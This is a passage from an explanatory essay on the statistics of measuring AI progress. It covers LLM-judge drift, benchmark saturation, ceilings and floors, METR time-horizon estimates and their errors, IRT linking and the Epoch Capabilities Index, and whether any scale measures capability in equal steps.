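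A panel of experts also blamed the test for the decline, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The panel also thought that the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a shift away from phonics.

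NAEP tested pupils again in 1988, and scores returned to their 1984 levels. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that, according to the new analysis, reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986. The large falls probably arose because the 1986 test had put the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) likewise attributes the drop partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. NAEP's officials still did not fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of the published trend. Their report advised against changing the measure when measuring change.

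### Regrading old answers

An AI laboratory can store every answer and mark them all again, whereas NAEP could not go back and give the 1984 pupils the 1986 test. In the eight-model example, a new judge would have to mark only 400 answers, 50 from each model, to put the whole series on one standard. The laboratory should then publish the old and new scores side by side, so that readers can see how much of the slope depends on the judge.

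The old and new judges should also mark some of the same answers before the old one becomes unavailable. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that companies may retire or update a model without notice, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Twenty shared essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change took about 100. Human marks on 100 essays also removed almost all of the false 133-point decline on average, with a remaining error of no more than about 13 points in 95% of cases.

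The answers that both judges grade have to resemble those the judge will grade in practice. Zhang and Yang found that GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on 48 specially chosen proposals, but by 0.73 on a larger collection. A correction based on the smaller set would have left more than a third of the larger shift uncorrected. To measure a trend, both judges should grade answers from early, middle and late models, since the shift may depend on the quality of the work.

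To detect whether a company has changed its judge without announcing it, the laboratory can have the current judge regularly mark a fixed set of human-marked answers. The answers and human marks stay the same, so any lasting change in the gap between the human's and the judge's marks must come from the judge. Li (2026) tested this in *Who Drifted* with a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash and detected a change of judge in all 60 runs. The laboratory needs a statistical method designed for continuous checking, because an ordinary test at the 5% significance level, repeated after every new mark, gave a false alarm in 75% of Li's runs where nothing had changed.

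A laboratory that rewrites a question, gives models new tools or raises the token budget should rerun the old models. Anthropic reran all earlier models after changing its ScreenSpot-Pro prompts. If some models are no longer available, a laboratory can run the oldest available one under both the old and new conditions to estimate the effect of the change, though that effect may differ for other models.

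Anthropic changed the judge for its Real-World Finance test, an internal evaluation set whose first version has 53 tasks. In the June system card, Anthropic scored four models on that version with the newer judge and warned that the results were not directly comparable with earlier ones, which came from a more lenient judge. Mythos 5 scored 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.6%. A reader who compared the new 70.0% with an older published score would tend to underestimate the improvement.

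The second version has 294 tasks, and an LLM judge chooses the better of two models' work on each. Anthropic converts the results into ratings and fixes Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,000 points so that ratings will remain comparable as it improves the tasks and the judge. But the gaps between models can still change. If one model wins 74% of its comparisons with another, the gap between them is 182 points. If a new judge preferred the same model 80% of the time, the gap would grow to 241 points, even if the models' work were the same. To keep the ratings comparable, Anthropic would need to have the new judge grade the old pairs too.

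## What happens when models near the top of the set?

The trend will flatten once models pass most of the items, even if a laboratory keeps its items, judge and test conditions the same. In the eight-model example, Model H passes 144 of the 200 items, so its successors can gain at most 56 more, however good they become. Evaluators call a set saturated when models score so near the top that their scores no longer distinguish them.

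### Equal steps and shrinking gains

Suppose each model has an ability θ, and its chance of passing an item follows the logistic curve

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Ability, θ, is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass, so each unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table below assumes for simplicity that all 200 items are equally hard, so a model with an ability of zero passes half of them. In the eight-model example, the log odds rise by about one unit a year, so each row represents roughly a year's progress.

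| Ability | Expected score | Gain on the row above | Standard error of the score | Standard error of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | | 3.5 points | 0.14 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 3.1 points | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 2.3 points | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 1.5 points | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 0.9 points | 0.53 |

Model H, at 72%, is close to the second row. If later models keep improving at the same rate, they will score about 88% one year after H, 95% after two years and 98% after three. The straight line fitted to the percentages predicts 94% after one year and an impossible 117% after two. Anyone watching the yearly gain fall from 15 points to seven and then three might conclude that progress was stalling.

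Ability also gets harder to measure. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which is small near the top, so a small error in the score there corresponds to a large error in ability. Dividing the standard error of the score by this slope gives

standard error of ability = 1/√(np(1 − p)).

The last two columns of the table therefore move in opposite directions. On a chart of percentage scores, the error bars are shortest for the models whose ability is least certain. It would take about 2,800 items to measure the ability of a model scoring 98% as precisely as 200 items measure that of a model scoring 50%.

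A one-unit difference in ability is harder to detect near the top of the set. If two models score 50% and 73%, the difference is 4.7 standard errors, treating their scores as separate samples. If they score 95% and 98%, it is only 1.6, and a significance test would miss a year's progress more than half the time. A model that passes all 200 items has a Wilson interval of 98.1% to 100%, so the interval for its ability starts at 3.95 and has no upper limit.

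Real sets mix easy and hard items, which delays saturation. Each item adds p(1 − p) to the precision, where p is the model's chance of passing that item. An item the model would pass half the time adds 0.25, while one it would pass 99% of the time adds about 0.01. It takes about 25 of the easier items to match one of the harder ones, so a set of 200 may have only a few dozen items that help measure the newest model.

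*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this pattern on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, but GPT-4o reached only 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. Meanwhile, the best score on the harder *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% in spring 2026. A reader who followed only MMLU would have seen almost no progress in that period, despite the large gains on the newer exam.

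### Wrong answer keys lower the ceiling

The highest score a model can honestly earn is often below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Lee, so the practical limit is about 93.5%. If a model fails every faulty item, its score is c × p, where c is the share of sound items and p is its pass rate on them. If c is 93.5%, a score of 90.2% means the model passed about 96.5% of the sound items.

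This correction makes a large difference near the top. The table shows the gain in ability from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, calculated with different ceilings from the same two MMLU scores.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain in ability |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.63 |
| 93.5% | 0.81 |
| 92% | 1.18 |

The estimated gain more than triples across an eight-point range of assumed ceilings, and half of that increase comes from the last point and a half. Nobody knows the ceiling that precisely, because some faulty questions still have a usable answer and a model will sometimes match a wrong answer key by luck.

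On a small set, a couple of bad items can have the same effect. A model that passes 196 of 200 items has an estimated ability of 3.9. If two of its four failures are due to wrong answer keys, it passed 196 of 198 sound items and its estimated ability is 4.6. The difference equals about eight months of progress in the eight-model example.

A known ceiling also helps detect contamination. A model that scored 97% on MMLU would have had to match the answer key on many faulty questions, most likely because it had seen the key.

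### A floor can turn slow progress into a jump

A multiple-choice test with four options has a floor of 25%, because a model can score that much by guessing. If p is the chance that the model knows the answer, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75p. As ability rises in equal steps from −5 to 0, the score goes from 25.5% to 26.3%, 28.6%, 33.9%, 45.2% and 62.5%. The first two steps add three points in total, and the last two add 29. If a model line improved steadily for five years, its scores would look nearly flat on a chart at first and then rise steeply.

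Tests where guessing earns no points have a floor at zero, which has the same effect. If two early models both fail every item, the laboratory can't tell how far apart they are, and the first model to pass a few items will look like a breakthrough.

An analyst can subtract the floor, but the result depends on where the floor is. Lee gives GPT-2's MMLU score as 32.4% and GPT-3's as 43.9%. With a floor of 25%, GPT-3's gain in ability is 1.12. If a model with no real knowledge could reach 30% by ruling out silly options, the gain would be 1.94, because GPT-2's score would be barely above the floor. With no floor, the gain would be 0.49.

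These early models also strongly influence a fitted slope. In a sensitivity analysis in *Think Fast* (June 2026), the fitted doubling time depended on the chosen floor once GPT-2 and GPT-3 were included. A long series helps to estimate a rate of progress only if the test could measure the earliest models in it.

### Time horizons with almost no upper limit

Time horizons have no maximum score, but they can saturate too. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Estimating it requires some tasks short enough that the model usually succeeds and others long enough that it usually fails. Without enough long tasks, the data give a lower bound on the horizon but only a weak upper bound.

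In early 2026, 31 of METR's 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and none took over 30 hours. The Decoder reports that only five took 16 hours or longer. The table shows how the estimates changed as Anthropic's models approached this limit.

| Model | Tasks in the set | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 4.4 |
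| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 228 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | at most 3.4 |

Roughly doubling the number of long tasks cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days.

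*I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the collection behind this interval had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. So the model had reached the hardest tasks but had not solved them all, and a few results strongly influenced the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours.

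The upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of METR's longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In a note for METR, Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only add successes. In the real data, the model occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve slope gently and cross 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter length.

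Barry also tried about ten other reasonable ways to fit the results, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Similarly, when METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while early models' horizons changed less. Fitting choices matter much less when there are plenty of tasks on both sides of the crossing point.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It described the result of at least 16 hours as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to The Decoder. The interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't make the measurement better, because the method resamples METR's existing tasks and can't account for the longer tasks METR lacks. When METR added the model to its chart on May 8, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

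### Why longer tasks are hard to add

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Fithian notes that METR typically has about four people attempt each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to take part, and some of those who do will fail the task, so their attempts will produce no usable time.

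METR therefore relies on estimates for most very long tasks. Barry compared estimates with actual times on tasks that had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors this large create a bias at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that somebody overestimated, another case of regression to the mean. A model that passes them can therefore get too long a horizon. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%. A statistical correction for the errors suggests a reduction of about 30% for frontier models, but Barry could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

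Human time may also no longer measure difficulty at this scale. METR wants each task to be one connected piece of work, so it doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task. Few real projects that take months are connected in this way. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that people normally split a month's software work into parts that several programmers can do at once. If AI systems can split it too, a model that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might complete much longer projects without becoming more capable. The essay adds that this probably won't fully work, since a team does better when everyone understands the whole project.

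Fithian raises the same problem from the statistical side. On the existing tasks, difficulty for AI is almost constant across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily with task length elsewhere. Nothing guarantees that it will keep rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If difficulty is flat between, say, 40 and 160 hours, a small improvement in a model could add two doublings to the horizon, whereas if it rises steeply there, a large improvement might add almost nothing.

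### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results on November 20, 2026. Their title describes the relevant capabilities as rapidly improving and "harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the enlarged set includes tasks with much longer estimated human completion times than before, more open-ended tasks, and some that require judgment.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The old collection could not have shown that models can finish week-long tasks, because all its tasks are shorter.

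A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means that the horizon grows tenfold in a year. The previous figure of 131 days implies about sevenfold growth. The new figure falls within METR's 95% interval for the old one, which ran from 107 to 161 days. Both the tasks and the models changed between the two estimates. New tasks alone could account for the 16% drop from 131 to 110 days, because the January revision had shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by 21%, with mostly the same models in both trends. Fitting the trend to the same models on both task sets would separate the two causes, at least for models that the old set could still measure.

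Nine days later, an outside analyst published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which examined METR's practice of treating each task's human time as exactly known. The analysis allowed for tasks that only one or two people had completed, failed human attempts, and estimated task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Individual horizons were much less stable. Their intervals widened by 14% when the analysis included the uncertainty in human times, and counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were all faster or all slower than average by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

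An error like this doesn't change the doubling time, because the same factor applies to every model. The doubling time does change if the error depends on the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger programmers, and the public data can't rule this out. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but a typical professional would need 60 hours for a task recorded as 30. Going from one to 30 hours takes 4.9 doublings, while going from one to 60 takes 5.9, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.0 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

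### Lower bounds, thresholds and rates

A saturated set can still give a good lower bound. METR had many tasks shorter than eight hours, and Claude Mythos Preview passed enough of them to put the lower end of its time horizon interval at 8.5 hours. If a company's safety rules required extra precautions for models with a horizon above eight hours, this result would be enough to apply them. The case for Opus 4.6 would be less clear, because its estimate of 12 hours is above the threshold but its interval starts at 5.3.

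The same data can't show that a model is below a high threshold. An interval extending to 55 hours could not have established that Mythos Preview's horizon was under 40 hours. This matters for safety testing because laboratories often want evidence that a model can't yet do something. Once a model passes nearly everything in a set, there are too few failures to provide that evidence, and the laboratory needs harder items or some other argument.

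The rate of progress also can't be measured reliably, because it depends on how far apart the models' horizons are. Suppose eight models are spread evenly over two years on a trend that doubles every 131 days, and the last one has a measured horizon of "at least 16 hours". The last model is on the trend if its true horizon is 16 hours, but if it is 64 hours, the doubling time fitted to all eight models falls to 108 days. A set with only five tasks of 16 hours or more can hardly distinguish these cases.

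Analysts can make this worse by entering the lower bound as if it were a measurement. Of the last three of the eight models, suppose only the first is at 16 hours and the other two have continued on trend. If all three are recorded at 16 hours, the fitted doubling time lengthens from 131 days to 169. Progress would seem to slow just as the models reached the limit of what the test can measure. Leaving the saturated models off the chart avoids that error but discards the most recent evidence, which is usually what a forecaster wants.

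Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that each of those patients survived for at least a certain time. The standard solution is to treat such results as censored. For a model recorded at "at least 16 hours", the statistical fit then uses the probability that its horizon is above 16 hours, instead of the probability of one exact value. This doesn't recover the missing information, but results from the latest models can still help rule out slow trends. The interval for the doubling time therefore has a firm limit on how slow progress could be and a weak one on how fast.

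## Do capability indices and time horizons remove the problem?

When models score near the maximum on a set, a laboratory can switch to a harder one, but the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. A model that scores 40% on the hard set may be better than one that scored 90% on the easy set. Capability indices and time horizons put both models on a single scale that covers easy and hard tasks. They rely on item response theory (IRT), a set of statistical methods for separating a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes IRT as psychology's response to a measurement crisis like the one AI evaluation faces now.

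### Joining two tests

IRT gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, in the same units. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The discrimination, α, determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point. The log odds of the score increase linearly with ability and equal α(C − D).

Suppose a laboratory has an easy test and a hard one. Its oldest model, J, took only the easy test, and its newest, N, took only the hard one. Three models in between took both.

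| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 27% | | −1 |
| K | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| L | 82% | 18% | 1.5 |
| M | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| N | | 73% | 4 |

The laboratory sets the scale's zero and unit by giving the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The abilities of J, K, L and M are then the log odds of their scores on that test. The gaps between K, L and M are the same on both tests, so the hard test also has a discrimination of 1. Each of the three has log odds 3 units lower on the hard test, so its difficulty is 3. Model N has log odds of 1 on the hard test, so its ability is 4. That is 5 units above J, although the two models never took the same test.

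That comparison depends entirely on K, L and M. Suppose these three had seen some of the easy test's answers in training, which raised their log odds on it by 0.5. The hard test would then appear 3.5 units harder than the easy one, and N's estimated ability would be 4.5. The estimates for every model above J would be half a unit too high, including those for any future model that takes only the hard test. Adding items to the hard test would not correct this. If the error began with the fifth of eight models spread evenly over two years, it would add a third of a unit a year to the slope. In the eight-model example from earlier sections, where log odds rise by about one unit a year, progress would look a third faster than it was.

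The link also has random error. If each test has 200 items and all the errors are independent, the estimated gap in difficulty has a standard error of 0.15 (about two months of progress) with three linking models and 0.27 (about three months) with one.

An error in the discrimination distorts a model's estimated ability more the further the model is from the linking models. If L had scored 20% on the hard test instead of 18%, and M 32% instead of 27%, the hard test would seem to have a discrimination of 1.25 and a difficulty of 2.6. N's estimated ability would fall from 4 to 3.4, although its score hadn't changed. Chance alone could easily produce differences of two and five points on 200 items.

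### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Its data are a table of models' benchmark scores, with gaps where a model hasn't taken a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the method works out benchmarks' relative difficulty wherever models have taken more than one of them. The fit doesn't use models' release dates, developers or computing power, so the method doesn't build in a steady rise over time.

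Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can be useful in different ways. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale, but WeirdML has a discrimination of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
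| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models with an ECI near 145, while WeirdML can compare models over a wider range.

Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together with a Bayesian model, which starts from wide ranges of possible values and narrows them to those that fit the scores. Each AI model's ECI is the average of its remaining range, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval around it. This is about a sixth shorter than a 95% interval from the same data. To be included, an AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes those that score only above or below that range.

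Each benchmark contributes one score per model, whether it has 50 items or 10,000. Epoch estimates a noise level for each benchmark from how far models' scores fall from the fitted curve, not from the number of items. This is sensible because the scatter includes models' particular strengths and differences in test conditions as well as sampling error. But the fit treats each deviation as independent. If one company's models do unusually well on programming, and most of their published scores are for programming benchmarks, their ECI will be too high and its interval too narrow.

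ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and converts every other result to match. A model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 15°C isn't 50% hotter than 10°C. The two anchor models have no error bars because Epoch fixes their values, but their benchmark scores still contain errors. If chance had made the measured gap between them 10% too wide, every other gap and every slope would be about 9% too small in ECI points. Dividing a later slope by an earlier one cancels this error.

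The index solves part of the problem with small sets. It can track progress after a benchmark saturates, and combining many benchmarks averages out some of their separate errors. But it can't correct a bias that many scores share, such as a larger token budget for newer models. Epoch AI calls its work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together" and wants better infrastructure for making scores comparable. Outsiders can't check all the links in Anthropic's AECI because it adds internal benchmarks.

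### Human time as the measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon is a close relative of the ECI. IRT normally infers a task's difficulty from which models pass it, whereas METR takes the difficulty from how long the task takes a person. If t is the human time for a task and h is a model's 50% horizon, the formula is

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t))).

The model's ability is log h, the task's difficulty is log t, and β is the slope. The chance of success is 50% when t = h and 80% when t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon.

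METR's March 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6 with natural logarithms. On the fitted curve, the model would pass about 80% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and about 20% of tasks ten times as long as that horizon.

METR fits h and β separately to each model's passes and failures. Estimating β this way adds noise. Alexander Barry's note for METR compared this method with several others by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. Using a single β for all the models gave the best predictions. With that method, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours.

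Because the curve fitted to each model uses only two numbers, a model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon, as Thomas Kwa describes in a note for METR. The 50% and 80% horizons are therefore not independent evidence.

METR's method has two advantages over an index. Models attempt largely the same tasks, so there is less need to link different tests, and an hour has a meaning outside the test. But the results depend on the human times. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a two-hour task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because too few people succeeded or it had no usable timings. METR also thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take on the job, because the people it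 times start with little background on the task.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

Under METR's formula, each doubling of human time is assumed to make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, which could rise at different rates for different task lengths but could never fall. In the fuller of their two versions, each task also has its own difficulty, so one 20-minute task can be much harder than another.

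Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes this way. To check that it was not an artifact of the fit, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions predicted better than METR's formula with a shared β on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes from pooling all 26 systems.

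Suppose, as an invented example, that difficulty rises by 0.2 units per doubling of human time in the flat stretch and by one unit per doubling above it. A tenfold gain in time horizon is about 3.3 doublings, so going from three minutes to 30 takes about 0.7 units of ability, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes 3.3. If ability rose steadily by one unit every four months, the first tenfold gain would take under three months and the next about 13. A chart of time horizons would show rapid progress followed by a slowdown, although the models had improved at a constant rate.

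In the flat stretch, the time a task takes humans also does little to predict whether an AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian compared a system with a four-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon. At every task length they plotted, the two had much more similar chances of success than other systems whose horizons were about as far apart. Current models have much longer horizons, so the problem mostly affects systems from the GPT-4 era, but METR's trend since 2023 begins with those systems.

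Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their fuller model without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published log horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong. The agreement depends on the curve being nearly straight across the whole set, which longer tasks could change.

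In other fields, the time a task takes humans may be a poor measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time predicted success poorly on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon could still be calculated from such tasks, but a longer horizon might not mean that a model was much better.

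### Why a slope can be sturdier than a level

In the reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, the doubling time barely changed even though errors in human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Both results can hold because METR fits the trend line to the logarithm of the horizon. If every human time is too long by a factor c, every horizon is too long by the same factor, and

log(c × h) = log c + log h.

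The whole line moves up by log c, and its slope stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at METR's earlier rate of one doubling every 131 days, it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. Barry's data support an error of roughly this size, since a single timed attempt typically differs from a task's true length by a factor of about 2.2.

Even a tenfold error in the horizons would move the date by only about 14 months. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by about a factor of ten, because METR doesn't model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Barry's alternative fits instead raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. This disagreement matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to trust a model with a one-hour task, but less for long-range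 forecasts, where Moss puts the effect at no more than about a year.

An error that depends on task length can change the slope. Suppose the recorded time is the true time raised to a power γ, with both measured in hours so that one-hour tasks are recorded correctly. The true doubling time is then γ times the measured one.

| True length of a task recorded as 30 hours | γ | True doubling time if METR measures 131 days |
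|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 1.14 | 149 days |
| 30 hours | 1.00 | 131 days |
| 60 hours | 0.83 | 109 days |

The last row is the case where stronger programmers did the harder tasks, the bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. The top row is the case where times for the longest tasks were overestimated. These biases have opposite effects, but nobody knows whether they are equally large.

There is some evidence that errors in human times affect recent models more. Barry added extra random errors to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate what they would be with no error. This correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5 but cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, according to the later part of the note for METR. The correction is very uncertain, but if Opus 4.6 were the last of eight models spread evenly over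 two years, it would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 141, an 8% change that is within the range ErnestScribbler found.

This bias may affect newer data more. If the latest models' horizons depend mainly on the very long tasks that METR added in November, a shared error in the estimated human times for those tasks will raise or lower only the end of the trend, which changes its slope.

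### The same results on different scales

Changing the definition of a horizon can change the measured rate of progress more than any of these errors. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI is as reliable as the people METR timed, who also fail long tasks more often than short ones. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

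For example, suppose people's log odds of success are 3 on one-minute tasks and fall by 0.3 with each doubling of length. An AI's log odds are A on one-minute tasks and fall by 0.5 with each doubling. Its 50% horizon is then A/0.5 doublings above one minute, and it matches people at (A − 3)/0.2 doublings. Increasing A by one adds two doublings to the 50% horizon but five to the length at which the AI matches people. That length is more sensitive to A because the AI's log odds and people's log odds fall at similar rates.

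Both numbers are in hours and correct for their definitions, but neither measures how much more capable the AI has become. Lewis argues that AI has no equal-interval scale. Without one, nobody can tell whether capability is growing exponentially or slowing down.

The table shows four imaginary models released a year apart, each with a horizon four times as long as the one before. The last column uses METR's formula with a β of 0.6.

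| Year | 50% horizon | Doublings since year 0 | Pass rate on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 | 70% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 | 84% |
| 3 | 64 hours | 6 | 92% |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, with yearly gains of 3, 12 and 48. It is steady when measured in doublings, with a gain of 2 each year, and slowing when measured by pass rate, with gains of 20, 14 and 8 points. All three columns rank the models in the same order, and each can be calculated from the others.

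Lewis finds much the same relationship in the real data. On METR's tasks, each gain of about six percentage points in the overall pass rate goes with one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis therefore thinks the exponential curve of the time-horizon chart and the nearly straight line of the ECI chart show essentially the same trend on different scales.

IRT doesn't settle which axis is right. The sizes of the gaps between models on the ECI come from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve, with only the curve's position and steepness varying between benchmarks. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores about as well and would change some of the gaps. If each benchmark could have a rising curve of any shape, the scores would still rank the models but would no longer determine the size of the gaps. Changing from one standard curve to another probably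 wouldn't change the broad picture. Lewis's deeper objection is that even on a perfect scale for answering benchmark questions, equal steps need not be equal steps in capability.

Time horizons may not be proportional to capability. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain between these two models would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis considers this absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would produce the exponential trend in horizons. A child who hasn't learned the multiplication tables may take many times as long as an adult to solve a multiplication problem, but few people would say the adult is that many times better at arithmetic.

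### What hours and predictions can rescue

Many practical questions don't need an equal-interval scale of capability. Suppose a company wants to know when models will be able to do software projects that take a person a month. METR's trend gives a forecast date, which is the same whether the chart's axis shows hours or doublings, as long as the fitted curve is the same. The company can act on that date without deciding whether going from a week to a month is a bigger advance than going from a day to a week. Hours are useful here because people already plan and pay for work in hours. An ECI of 160 has no such meaning by itself, although it implies a score on each benchmark. For example, Epoch's published difficulty and discrimination values imply a score of about 96% on ARC-AGI.

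Successful predictions can also justify choosing one scale over another. If the logarithm of the horizon has followed a straight line for years, and the line keeps predicting how new models do on new tasks, forecasters have a good reason to use that scale, even if it doesn't measure capability in equal steps. Lewis's comparison with temperature supports this. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed because the liquids expand at slightly different rates, and nobody had a true scale to check them against. Scientists improved the instruments and the theory together until they had one. Lewis doubts that the same will happen for AI, partly because people keep designing new benchmarks around tasks that are difficult for current models.

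Another advantage of forecasting in hours is that errors are easier to see than in a forecast that AI will become "much more capable". According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra's median forecast in January 2026 was that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra could see that the forecast was probably too low.

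This reply supports a narrower claim than people often draw from the charts. "The length of software tasks that models can do doubles about every four months" is a claim about tasks and how long they take humans, and new results can confirm or refute it. "AI is improving exponentially" also requires capability to be proportional to hours, which can't be established from METR's data. Claims of a slowdown based on shrinking gains in benchmark scores need the same assumption about scores. In both cases, the useful part for a forecaster is the claim about which tasks models will be able to do, and when.

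## Can such data show that progress has sped up?

Claiming that progress has sped up means comparing two slopes on the same scale. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so it is 2 if scores now rise twice as fast as before.

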